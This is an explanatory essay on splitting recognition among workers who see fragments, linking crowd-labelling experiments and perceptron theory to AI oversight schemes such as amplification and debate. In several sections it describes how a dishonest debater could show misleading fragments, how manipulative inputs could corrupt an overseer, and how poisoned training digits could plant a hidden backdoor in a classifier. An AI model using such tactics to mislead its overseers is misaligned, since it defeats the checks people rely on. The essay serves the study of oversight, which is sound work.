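# Splitting pattern recognition among workers who each see only a fragment

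## What does it mean to split recognition among workers who see only fragments?

Recognition means working out what an input is or contains, such as which kind of room a photograph shows, whether a chest scan has a nodule in it, or which entries in a ledger are forged. Normally one person or program sees the entire input. Splitting recognition means cutting the input into pieces, giving each piece to a worker who sees nothing else, and combining the answers. AI safety researchers care how well this works because some of them hope to supervise powerful AI systems by breaking the work into parts small enough for a person to trust. Recognition is an obvious place for that plan to fail, since people recognise things at a glance and mostly cannot explain how.

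In *Recognizing Jumbled Images*, Parikh (2011) cut photographs of indoor scenes into grids of 36 squares and posted the squares one at a time on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. For half a cent, a worker looked at a single square, which might show the pedal of an exercise bike or only floor, and picked one of eight kinds of room: bathroom, bedroom, dining room, gym, kitchen, living room, movie theater or staircase. Ten people labelled each square. If four of the ten who saw a patch of floor chose "gym", that patch gave 0.4 of a vote to "gym". The label with the most votes over all 36 squares became the answer for the photograph. One photograph took 360 judgments and cost $1.80.

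Each square here is a fragment, the part of the input that one worker sees. A worker is a person or model that answers a small question about a fragment without seeing the rest. The combination rule is the procedure that turns the workers' answers into one answer, in this case by adding up the votes. The baseline for any such scheme is the whole view, in which one observer looks at the uncut photograph.

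### Factored cognition, amplification and debate

Parikh wanted to learn where machine vision lagged behind human vision. Safety researchers later proposed similar arrangements to address a different problem. To train a system, someone must be able to tell good performance from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, that one person can neither do nor take in well enough to judge someone else's attempt.

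Factored cognition means solving a task by splitting it into subtasks that people or models do mostly independently, then combining the results. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that works on using machine learning for deliberation, presents a thought experiment that starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. Suppose this person can hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes and can delegate in the same way. After two rounds of delegation, up to 10,101 workers, including the original person, have done a total of about 2,500 hours of work, with none working for longer than 15 minutes. Ought asks which tasks would stay out of reach however many rounds are added.

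Amplification means making an overseer more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to many copies of itself or to trained assistants. Christiano and colleagues turn it into a training method. A human expert receives a question, asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes an answer. The model learns to predict these answers. This makes it a better assistant, so the next round of answers improves and the model's training target keeps changing. When a question comes with a document too large for the expert to read, the expert looks only at small parts of it and tries to reach subquestions that depend on isolated facts.

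That paper's experiments covered five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The researchers state plainly that this sheds no light on whether people can decompose messy real tasks. Only the overseer works from pieces, while the model receives the whole context and may learn to treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because solving pieces independently can be much less efficient. A classifier trained this way could look at the entire picture even though no supervisor ever did.

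In debate, two AI systems compete in a zero-sum game before a judge who knows or sees less than they do. Each answers the same question, and they take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which it treats as something to test in each setting. If the question includes an image too big to show the judge, the debaters may choose small parts to reveal, as little as one pixel, but they cannot falsify them. The method fails without that guarantee, just as debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

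### How small the pieces have to be

One reason for small pieces is the volume of data. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Such a picture would fill about 1,200 ultra-high-definition screens. But volume alone would allow fairly large pieces, such as a full screen that a worker studies for an afternoon.

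The worry about manipulation is a reason to make the fragments much smaller. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding overseers does not help, because ten copies of a person who all read the same argument will all fall for it. He instead proposes breaking each query into pieces simpler than the simplest attack that works on an individual. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that a single short sentence is unlikely to subvert a judge, and that spreading an attempt over many sentences gives the opposing debater time to point it out.

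Christiano offers a provisional definition of "simpler", which he expects a better one to replace. Suppose someone draws queries at random using a mixture of sensible strategies, and let µ(Q) be the probability of drawing the query Q. The complexity of Q is then k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so rare queries are complex. Half of the time, the person draws a query and then takes one of the N subqueries that come up in answering it. A subquery that could have come from many different queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on therefore has a probability above Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N. It counts as simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of those candidates. With N = 16 that fraction is 1/32, so the subquery must lose about 5 bits of information about where it came from. In a photograph, a square from which a worker can guess the whole scene gives little protection, while a patch of bare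 floor gives a lot but helps least with recognition.

He also estimates how much simplicity would be enough. One person generating a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He suspects that deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a small team could cover the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He feels "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ queries and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and he is unsure where in between attacks would appear. These are intuitions about a careful, well-briefed reader, and he did not run the search.

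A range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs corresponds to only about 6 to 24 pixels in 4-bit greyscale. Each pixel has one of 16 values, so n pixels can take 16ⁿ forms. That is about 17 million for six pixels, 268 million for seven, 8 × 10²⁸ for 24, and more than 10³⁰ for 25. For text, the range is two to seven words if any word from a vocabulary of 10,000 may follow any other, or about 10 to 38 words of typical English, where most sequences never occur. This conversion treats a number of random queries as a number of possible inputs, which is fair only if all inputs are about equally likely. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so one could argue for a somewhat larger patch, but an attacker need not choose a likely one.

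Discussions of amplification distinguish two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who gets between 15 minutes and a day with an input and reads as much as the time allows, including the assistants' answers. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a set so small that a table of stored replies could replace the person, and this limit covers both the original question and the assistants' answers. A low-bandwidth overseer can still handle large objects by passing them along without reading them. For example, it might ask a copy of itself "Is there an ear in [A]?", where [A] stands for the left half of a picture that neither of them ever sees in full. The copy splits [A] again and passes the halves on.

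Parikh's workers were far from the low-bandwidth limit, although they seem to have had very little to go on. Parikh resized the photographs so that the longer side measured 256 pixels. A square with sides a sixth of that length, about 43 pixels, could hold some 1,800 pixels, and even in 4-bit grey it could take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. If people cannot recognise something with a quarter of an hour for each crop of this size, they will not manage it with six pixels at a time. If they succeed with these crops, they may still fail with six pixels at a time.

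### Four choices that separate the schemes

An experimenter must decide how large each fragment is, what kind of fragment the workers get, who picks it, what the workers remember and what they may report. Changing any one of these gives a different experiment, even if the picture and the number of workers stay the same.

A crop, such as one of Parikh's squares, keeps fine detail but loses the layout of the scene. A blurred version of the whole picture is a fragment only in the sense that it lacks detail, so a worker can see where the large shapes are but cannot identify them. Scattered pixels keep a little of both detail and layout. When the input is a dataset, each fragment is a share of the records, and what a worker can recognize depends heavily on how the records are divided. A clerk who holds every transaction of one customer can notice a sudden change of habit, but would not see it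 in an equal number of transactions drawn at random from the whole bank.

Researchers can choose the fragments at random or with a fixed grid, as Parikh did. She divided each indoor picture into 36 squares and each outdoor one into 144, then kept a random 36 of the 144 because labelling them all would have cost too much. In amplification, the worker chooses the fragments and can decide where to look next after reading the previous answer. In debate, the debaters choose, and they have seen the whole picture and have a stake in the outcome. An honest debater can go straight to the ear, which works much better than choosing at random. A dishonest one can pick the single stretch of cat that looks most like dog, and the only safeguard is an opponent with the same access and the opposite incentive.

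Strict factored cognition allows workers no memory of other subtasks, since each subtask should be solvable without knowledge of the others. Parikh showed the squares in isolation but reports no rule against one person labelling several squares of the same photograph, so some workers may have been influenced by squares they had already seen. Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. In theory the restriction does no harm, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score, but they suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes. Memory weakens the scheme as a security measure, because an overseer who reads six pixels at a time and remembers a thousand such readings has taken in 6,000 pixels.

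The last design choice is what a worker may pass on. Parikh's workers could send one of eight labels, which is 3 bits. Someone who saw a wooden bench and thought of both a gym and a theater had to pick one, and the doubt showed up only as disagreement among the ten workers. A score from each worker would keep some of that doubt. A description ("a metal bar runs off the right-hand edge") keeps far more, and lets another worker ask whether the bar continues in the neighbouring square. But a description also takes up more of the reader's limited input, and free text from a worker who has been fooled or corrupted could itself be an attack, so a low-bandwidth overseer has to refuse it or split it up too.

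### Finding an answer and checking one

Parikh's workers had to find the answer. Nobody told them that the photograph showed a gym, and their vote was based on the squares alone. The judge in a debate checks answers proposed by two parties who have seen everything. People confuse the two jobs because both involve looking at fragments, but the judge's can be much easier. Irving and colleagues compare the difference to the one in complexity theory between problems that a computer can solve quickly (the class P) and problems whose solutions it can check quickly (the class NP). The idea that verifying a solution is easier than finding one also motivates *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras.

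Irving and colleagues illustrate this method by counting prime numbers, and it also works on a pile of documents. Suppose Alice has read a file of one million records and claims that exactly 312 are forged. Counting them takes a million readings. To check her claim, the judge asks Alice how many forgeries are in each half of the file and confirms that the two numbers add up to 312. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, who has also read the file and wins by exposing an error, points to that half. Alice splits it in the same way. After 20 halvings, they disagree about one record, and the judge reads it to see who is right.

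The judge has opened only one record out of a million, but the check works only if Bob has read the file and wants to win, and if the judge can tell a forged record from a genuine one by looking at it alone. If a forgery shows only when two records are compared, for instance because they carry the same serial number, the last step fails because the single record the judge sees looks ordinary.

Finding an answer also requires a search that checking one avoids. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing the best holiday destination. If the judge can compare two places, a debate needs two moves: Alice names one, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification has to compare the candidates in a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of their number, because nobody in it knows at the start which candidate deserves attention. A worker who has not seen a picture likewise does not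 know which of its squares deserve attention, since most of them are floor.

Checking an answer requires someone who has already seen the whole. In debate, the two AI systems under supervision have seen it, so oversight researchers can settle for checking. A Mechanical Turk crowd given 36 squares and no proposed answer has to find the answer itself.

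## Can seeing be broken into small explicit steps, and at what cost?

Parikh's workers needed almost no instructions because each square was still a small picture, which they could look at as they would any other. A worker who gets six pixels cannot rely on ordinary eyesight. Somebody has to tell that worker what to do with the pixels, which requires knowing a procedure that starts with pixels and ends with "gym".

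People are bad at supplying explicit procedures for seeing. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, later blamed early AI researchers' idea of intelligence. He said they equated it with what highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess or calculus, and did not think a child needed it to tell a coffee cup from a chair. Once programs could do algebra, many researchers expected vision to follow soon.

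Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," and that people notice simple processes that work badly more than complex ones that work flawlessly. People who struggled with long division at school can still recite the steps, and a teacher could give each step to a different pupil, but nobody can list the steps they use to recognise their sister in a crowd. They can mention her red hair, but many other women have red hair, and that description doesn't help a pupil who sees only a patch of her coat.

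Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection keeps improving a skill for as long as animals depend on it, so the oldest skills are the most refined. He credits the sensory and motor parts of the brain with a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Old skills run without conscious attention, so on this account a feeling of ease is a sign of intricate machinery. The theory fits the ease of recognizing faces and voices or catching a ball, and the difficulty of algebra, but it fits reading less well. Writing is only a few thousand years old, yet a fluent adult reads a word at a glance and cannot say how. Long practice seems to hide a skill's steps as thoroughly as evolution does, which makes them just as hard to divide among workers.

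### Recognition as arithmetic

The calculation inside a trained image classifier does lead from pixels to a label, though, and every step is simple enough for a schoolchild to do.

One small neural network that sorts handwritten digits takes as input a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The network has a middle layer of 128 units. Each unit stores a number, called a weight, for each pixel. It multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the 784 products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Ten output units then do the same with the 128 results, except that they keep negative totals. This gives one score for each digit from 0 to 9, and the highest score is the answer.

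The middle layer needs 784 × 128 = 100,352 multiplications and the output layer needs 128 × 10 = 1,280, for a total of 101,632. At 10 seconds each, one person would need about 12 days without sleep, or 35 eight-hour working days. The additions would take roughly the same amount of time.

More people can make this much faster. All the multiplications in the middle layer can happen at once, so 100,352 people could finish them in one round of 10 seconds. Adding 785 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds, because each round halves how many are left. Replacing negative totals takes one more round, the output layer takes one for multiplying and eight for adding, and finding the largest of ten scores takes four. The total is 25 rounds, or a little over four minutes if nobody makes a mistake and passing slips takes no time.

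In the first round each worker sees one pixel and one weight, a far smaller fragment than any of Parikh's squares. The rest of the arithmetic is the combination rule. So recognition can in principle be split into pieces that mean nothing to the people who hold them, and the result is exactly as accurate as the network.

The time and money required grow quickly with the size of the network. If a classifier needs 4 billion multiplications for each photograph, one person would take about 1,270 years to do them, and a million people would take 11 hours if none ever had to wait for another. At the half a cent that Parikh paid for each answer, one photograph would cost $20 million, compared with the $1.80 she paid.

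Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing the retina does by comparing it with robot vision programs. The retina is connected to the brain by about a million fibres, each signalling differences in light over space or time in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one such edge or movement, so a full image takes 100 million. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, which comes to a billion instructions a second. A person taking 10 seconds per instruction would need about 317 years to do one second of the retina's work.

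Moravec also estimates that people calculate at under a millionth of a MIPS, which is less than one instruction a second. By his figures, which quantify his paradox, a person's retina is more than a billion times faster than the same person's deliberate arithmetic.

The retina only picks out edges and movement, and identifying things happens further along. Moravec scales up from the retina to the whole brain by size, taking the brain to be about 100,000 times as large. This gives 100 million MIPS, and one second of that would take a person about 32 million years. This step is much shakier than the first. He counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would cut the estimate by a factor of 100. One second would then take 317,000 years, which is still impractical.

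Recognition itself may take much less work than either figure suggests. If one multiplication counts as one instruction, the photograph classifier does about as much work on a picture as the retina does in four seconds by Moravec's estimate.

### What the workers would be checking

Workers running the digit network by hand could check every product and sum, but they could not tell whether the weights were good. The network's ability to recognize digits comes from those weights. If they were random, the same 101,632 multiplications would produce a worthless answer, and no worker would notice anything odd.

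The weights come from training, typically on tens of thousands of digits that people labelled after seeing each one whole. The scheme therefore still depends on someone seeing the whole digit, but this happens earlier, during labelling. Training then combines people's labels into weights that mean nothing individually.

Overseers could check every worker's arithmetic and still miss a flaw in the network. Suppose whoever trained it had secretly added a few thousand sevens with a white dot in one corner to the training data, all labelled 1. The network would probably learn to classify a seven with a dot as a 1. Given such a seven, a hundred thousand honest workers could do their multiplications perfectly and return the wrong digit, and rechecking their work would give the same result.

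Checking the arithmetic is also the easy part if two opponents dispute it. Suppose Alice and Bob both run the digit network, with the same weights, on the same image and disagree about the score for 7. They can find the disputed step by repeated halving, as in the earlier search for one disputed record among a million. The score is a sum of 129 numbers, so eight halvings bring them to one product of a weight and a result from the middle layer. If they disagree about that result, it is a sum of 785 numbers, and ten more halvings bring them to one pixel times one weight. The judge does that multiplication and never has to decide whether the picture shows a 7.

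Amplification would not take 1,270 years either, because the person answers only one level of a question and the model does the rest at machine speed. That speed matters to Christiano, who thinks a method like his would almost certainly fail if it were even ten times slower than competing AI systems. But amplification cannot use the weights of an ordinary classifier, because weights that nobody understands are what it is supposed to replace. It needs steps that people can endorse, and the argument from arithmetic does not provide any.

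### An overseer that a table could replace

The low-bandwidth overseer makes this problem worse, because a table of stored replies could replace the person. Christiano feels fairly safe with 10⁸ inputs, and a table of that size would be large but not absurd. One person answering 200,000 queries a year would need 500 years to fill it, and a team of a hundred would need five.

If a low-bandwidth overseer could recognise a cat, then so could a lookup table, given enough lookups and some way of passing along material that no single lookup reads. The digit network shows that this implication is no reason to reject the idea. Multiplying two four-digit numbers has exactly 10⁸ possible inputs, so a table can list every product. A multiplication table and an addition table are enough to run the network, and neither contains any information about what digits look like.

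The argument does rule out relying on human eyesight. Someone looking at a whole photograph can draw on a lifetime of seeing, but someone looking at six pixels can contribute only what fits in the table's entry for those pixels, perhaps "dark on the left, light on the right". The knowledge about cats must therefore be either in learned weights that nobody has examined or in the way people design the lookups to fit together. Judging by Minsky's remark, people will probably find that design very hard.

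### Knowledge that works only on the whole

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued with Christiano about amplification at length, thinks a good part of the knowledge will be lost. His example is translation, which Christiano had also used. A translator's skill is stored in the connections of their brain, and they can use it only on the kind of input they learned from, which is whole sentences in context. A translator who sees one word at a time can't use most of that skill. They can't write it down first either, because they can't inspect it.

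His example for images is photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends reliably tell them apart by small differences in the features or geometry of the face, but cannot explain from memory what those differences are, so there is no first subquestion to ask. By contrast, breaking "cat or dog?" into questions about ears and muzzles looks feasible because people can name those differences.

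Christiano accepts part of this. He proposes to keep breaking tasks down anyway, and acknowledges that certain abilities will be lost when the overseer can respond only to something like the billion most common queries. He expects to recover them another way. For translation, the system could learn to use outside information, including human translators. For images, he thinks the amplified system could work up from claims about single pixels to lines, then ears, then the animal, an idea he tried out in an informal debating game. This process would be very different from human seeing, but his proposal doesn't require the two to be alike.

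Christiano claims that some explicit process can recognise the cat, and Wei Dai claims that the human process will stop working if it is divided. Both could be right. The real conflict is over the two faces. An explicit process could measure hundreds of distances on each photograph and find the few that separate the two people, even though no friend of theirs could list them. But to find those few, the process needs photographs already labelled with the right names, and the labels have to come from somebody who knows both people and sees the whole face.

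Wei Dai sees a dilemma in any such help from outside. If the system learns from people who take in large inputs, a manipulative input may corrupt them, and the system then learns from their corrupted answers. If they see only small inputs, the knowledge remains inaccessible, as before. He also asks what amplification adds if the system ends up learning the skill from examples, as ordinary machine learning does.

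Early reading machines are some evidence that recognition can be broken into small explicit steps and still work well enough for practical use. Moravec reports that at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, good programs could read most printed and typewritten text. They used hand-built detectors for parts of letter shapes and did very little learning. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. Moravec's explanation is that a program at this scale weighs its input against many hypotheses using many adjustable numbers, which a learning procedure sets better than an overburdened programmer.

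This is encouraging for Christiano on simple shapes and discouraging on everything else. Printed letters are about the easiest case in vision, since there are few of them and type designers drew them to be told apart. Even there, hand-written programs lost to learned ones once computers were fast enough for learning. That matters because Christiano aims to match what an ordinary machine learning system could do without his safeguards. He can still answer that hand-written programs had only a few programmers behind them, while an amplified system could apply an enormous amount of reasoning to each picture. Nobody in this exchange had tested whether that makes up the difference.

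Wei Dai argued that if people who see only small inputs are following a procedure somebody else worked out, they are serving as "human transistors", and a computer could run the procedure without them. Christiano gave two reasons for keeping amplification. First, the procedure might work but be hopelessly slow, in which case amplification can train a fast model to imitate it. Second, a person given even quite small inputs can still do much more than a hand-coded rule. He considers the first reason more important. The second has little force for images, because a person can do very little with a handful of grey pixels that a short program could not.

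Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the broadest version of the worry in 2018. He asked Christiano to imagine copies of an agent that runs for no more than a day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that takes a grasp of calculus to understand. He could see one way, in which the agents operate, step by step, a machine that runs a much smarter program. They would then be like an immortal dog trained to work a computer, and their own understanding would play no part in the result.

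Yudkowsky accepts that a whole can have abilities its parts lack. He cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle meant it to show that running a program is not understanding. Yudkowsky thinks that the man and rules together can understand Chinese, but that the man has no influence on what the system says. Likewise, the workers who run the digit network by hand may be careful and honest, but that doesn't stop the network from calling a dotted seven a 1.

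Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky seemed to disagree about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that he hoped to settle it by experiment, using simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed. He agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that are not pursuing anything harmful and combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimization. Recognition is a useful test of whether combining agents adds ability, because their results can be compared with those of someone who sees the whole pattern. Inventing a new training method has no such clear standard.

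### Where the paradox stands

In 1998, Moravec reported that one MIPS was enough to track a white line or spot on a mottled background, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. He expected that 10,000 MIPS would let a program find three-dimensional objects in clutter, since existing programs could do this in about an hour at 10 MIPS. He had no data beyond that. He predicted that hardware to match the brain would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s.

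Moravec was not far off on raw arithmetic. A high-end graphics card of the 2020s does very roughly 100 trillion simple operations a second, which matches his estimate for the whole brain, although such cards cost more than $1,000 and his estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred. Ordinary phones now recognise their owner's face and turn speech into text, and recognising faces and voices are both skills that his paradox covers. These are narrow skills, so they do not show that a machine has the general visual competence of a one-year-old, let alone the mobility, but "difficult or impossible" is no longer a fair description of recognising things in pictures.

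The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox ever predicted well which problems would be hard for AI. He thinks it reflects more about which problems the field finds worth working on. That may be too dismissive, since very able people worked on vision in the 1980s and got stuck. But his doubt is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, and in particular not to infer that recognition cannot be split just because people find it hard to describe.

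However, the progress came from learning, not from discovering how people see. Engineers can build a program that recognises a face and still be unable to list its steps in terms a worker could understand. But they can examine the program, whereas Minsky could not open up his own visual system. The digit network's 101,632 weights and 138 constants fit in a small file, and anyone can change one, rerun the network and see which digits it classifies differently.

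## When do separate judgments on fragments add up to the right answer?

Parikh's combination rule and the digit network both add up separate judgments on fragments. Adding makes work easy to split because no worker has to wait for another's answer. For some patterns, it does as well as any rule that uses the whole pattern. For others, it fails no matter how many workers take part or how well each one sees its fragment.

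### When adding is the best rule

Suppose a photograph shows either a gym or a kitchen. The likelihood ratio of a fragment is the probability of finding it in a photograph of a gym, divided by the probability of finding it in a photograph of a kitchen. If 20% of fragments from gyms show rubber matting and 1% of those from kitchens do, a fragment showing matting has a ratio of 20. If white tiles are three times as common in kitchens, a fragment showing tiles has a ratio of 1/3. The log-likelihood ratio, written λ below, is the logarithm of this number. It is positive for fragments more common in gyms, negative for those more common in kitchens, and zero for those equally common in both.

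Now take fragments x₁ to xₙ and assume that they are independent once the true class is fixed. This means that among photographs of gyms, one square tells you nothing about what the others show, and the same goes for kitchens. Bayes' rule and independence give the first line, and taking logarithms gives the second:

P(gym | x₁…xₙ) / P(kitchen | x₁…xₙ) = [P(gym) / P(kitchen)] × [P(x₁ | gym) / P(x₁ | kitchen)] × … × [P(xₙ | gym) / P(xₙ | kitchen)]

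log odds of gym = log prior odds + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

Each λ depends on only one fragment. A worker who reports it passes on everything in that fragment relevant to the question, and an observer who sees all the fragments at once cannot improve on the sum of the λs.

Workers who can only vote lose some of this, but the same formula still gives the right weight for each vote. If a worker is right with probability p whichever room it is, the weight is log(p/(1−p)). In natural logarithms that is 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time and 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time, so one 90% worker outweighs five 60% workers but not six. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* recounts that Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for a centre that receives only separate decisions. When all the workers are equally reliable, and gyms and kitchens are equally common, that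 rule is a majority vote.

If 35 workers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that a majority (18 or more) is right is about 89%. With 101 such workers it is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the number of workers grows.

### When workers make the same mistake

All of that gain comes from the workers' judgments being independent. If all 35 rely on the same cue, they give the same answer, and the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as any one worker.

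Partly shared mistakes are more typical. Suppose four photographs in five are ordinary, and each worker gets these right 70% of the time. The fifth is misleading, such as one of a kitchen with a treadmill by the window and a rubber floor, and each worker gets it right only 20% of the time. Each worker is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 35 workers is right just under 80% of the time, and a million workers would do no better than 80%, because the majority gets nearly every ordinary photograph right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

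The size of the majority also becomes a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose that gyms and kitchens are equally common and 28 of the 35 workers say "gym". If the votes were independent, each vote in the margin of 21 would multiply the odds of a gym by 1.5, giving about 5,000 to 1. The true odds are about 1.6 to 1. On an ordinary photograph, 24 or 25 workers are typically right, but on a misleading one, 28 are typically wrong, so 28 votes for "gym" is what a misleading photograph of a kitchen tends to produce. A vote of 23 to 12 is much better evidence, with odds of about 24 to 1.

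In *Decentralized Detection*, a survey of how to combine reports from many sensors, Tsitsiklis writes that the independence assumption is reasonable when the sensors are looking for a known signal and each has its own separate noise. It fails when their noise is related or the signal is unknown. "Gym" is an unknown signal in this sense because there are many gyms, and the 36 squares from one photograph all show the same one, under the same lights and through the same lens.

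### Two squares that match

Shared mistakes limit how accurate the combined judgment can be. When a pattern lies only in how the fragments relate to each other, the separate judgments may contain no useful information to combine.

Suppose a picture has two squares, each independently black or white with equal chance, and the task is to decide whether they match. One worker sees only the left square, which is black. Half of the matching pictures have a black left square, and so do half of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same is true if the square is white, or if the worker sees the right square instead. The logarithms therefore add up to 0 however many workers judge each square.

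Letting the workers give arbitrary scores instead of honest estimates does not help. Suppose the left worker scores a for black and b for white, and the right worker scores c for black and d for white. If the total must exceed some threshold t exactly when the squares match, then a + c and b + d must both be above t, while a + d and b + c must not. Adding the first pair gives a + b + c + d > 2t, but adding the second pair gives a + b + c + d ≤ 2t, so no scores can meet both requirements.

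If each worker instead reports the colour of their square, somebody can compare the two reports and tell whether the squares match. A colour is one bit, the same size as a vote, but it describes a square rather than giving an opinion about the match, and the person combining the reports compares them instead of adding up opinions. Voting can still fail when the fragments are bigger. Suppose a picture has 36 squares, each black or white at random, and the task is to decide whether the number of black squares is even. A worker who sees 35 of them learns nothing about the answer, but 36 one-bit reports, one for each square's colour, are enough to determine it.

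### Whether a figure is in one piece

Recognising a random checkerboard is an artificial task, but in *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) found the same obstacle in a natural question about a drawing, whether all its parts are connected.

Minsky and Papert studied machines that decide "by weighing evidence", and called them perceptrons after the work of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A perceptron works much like Parikh's crowd. Many small tests each check a black-and-white figure for some feature and give a 1 or a 0. The machine adds up the weighted results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The tests must be restricted, or a single one could look at the entire figure and decide the answer alone. Minsky and Papert considered two restrictions in particular. In a diameter-limited perceptron, all the points that a test looks at lie within a fixed distance of each other.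 In an order-limited perceptron, each test looks at no more than a fixed number of points, which may be far apart.

Workers who each see only a fragment can recognize some patterns that seem to need the whole view. For example, a figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so three points in a line, with the outer two black and the middle one white, show that a black figure is not convex. Workers who see three pixels each can therefore decide whether the figure is convex, by rejecting it if any of them finds such a triple. This takes many checks, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs of end points, and most of the checks find nothing. A debate would need far fewer, since a debater who had seen the figure could point to one bad triple.

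Connectedness is different. The proof for diameter-limited perceptrons needs four figures that differ only at their two ends. In one such set, each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. A short stroke at each end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and the four combinations give the four figures.

| Left stroke joins the middle bar to | Right stroke joins the middle bar to | Result |
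|---|---|---|
| top | top | two pieces (the bottom bar is loose) |
| bottom | top | one piece |
| top | bottom | one piece |
| bottom | bottom | two pieces (the top bar is loose) |

If the bars are several times longer than the widest view any worker has, no worker sees both ends. Some workers see part of the left end, some see part of the right end, and the rest see the same thing in all four figures.

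When both strokes are at the top, the figure is in two pieces, so the total score must not exceed the threshold. Moving the left stroke to the bottom makes the figure one piece, so the total must rise above the threshold, and only the workers on the left can have raised it. If the left stroke is put back and the right one is moved instead, the scores of the workers on the right must likewise rise by enough to cross the threshold on their own.

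When both strokes move to the bottom, the workers on the left see exactly what they saw when only the left stroke moved, so their scores rise by the same amount. Likewise, the scores of the workers on the right rise by as much as when only the right stroke moved. The total is therefore higher than for either connected figure, and the machine must answer "one piece". That answer is wrong because the top bar is not attached to the rest of the figure.

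This is the same problem as the two matching squares, because the figure is in one piece exactly when its two ends differ. The argument holds whatever question each worker answers about their fragment and whatever weights the answers are given. Minsky and Papert point out that the proof involves neither learning nor probability, so better training would not help.

The method also fails when each worker sees scattered points instead of one small patch. Minsky and Papert found that on a 100 by 100 grid with opposite edges joined, some of the tests would each have to cover many hundreds of points. According to Wang (2000), the number required grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of points in the picture. A low-bandwidth overseer who reads six pixels at a time sees far fewer points than these tests require.

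*What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, by Doroudi, recounts that Minsky and Papert were surprised to find that a perceptron can, however, detect connectedness if the figure is guaranteed to have no holes. This works because of a counting rule that goes back to Leonhard Euler. The number of black pixels, minus the number of pairs of black pixels that share an edge, plus the number of 2-by-2 blocks that are entirely black, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. If there are no holes, a total of 1 therefore means that the figure is connected. No worker has to see more than four pixels, and the workers' results are simply added.

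The count is 1 for all four figures. Two of them are a single piece without a hole. The other two have two pieces, but the strokes join the bars at both ends and enclose a hole, which cancels the extra piece in the count. The count therefore can't be used to distinguish one piece from two without the guarantee, which is a fact about the entire picture that no worker who sees only four pixels can confirm.

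### Naming what crosses the border

The four figures are easy to tell apart once the workers stop voting. Each worker sees the left, middle or right third of the picture and names the lines that reach the border of their fragment, giving lines the same name if they join inside it.

Suppose the left stroke joins the middle bar to the top bar. The left worker reports that three bars cross the border, that the upper two belong to a piece called A, and that the lowest belongs to B. The middle worker reports three separate bars running straight across. If the right stroke joins the middle bar to the bottom bar, the right worker calls the top bar C and the lower two D. Someone who sees only these reports can merge the names. A and C share the top bar, A and D share the middle bar, and B and D share the bottom bar, so there is only one piece. If the right stroke had joined the upper two bars instead,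 there would be two pieces. A worker also has to report any piece that touches no border, because no other worker can see it.

So small fragments are enough for this problem, but an independent vote fails. Instead, the first layer of workers must report how the parts of their fragments connect to the borders, without judging the figure, and a second layer must fit the reports together.

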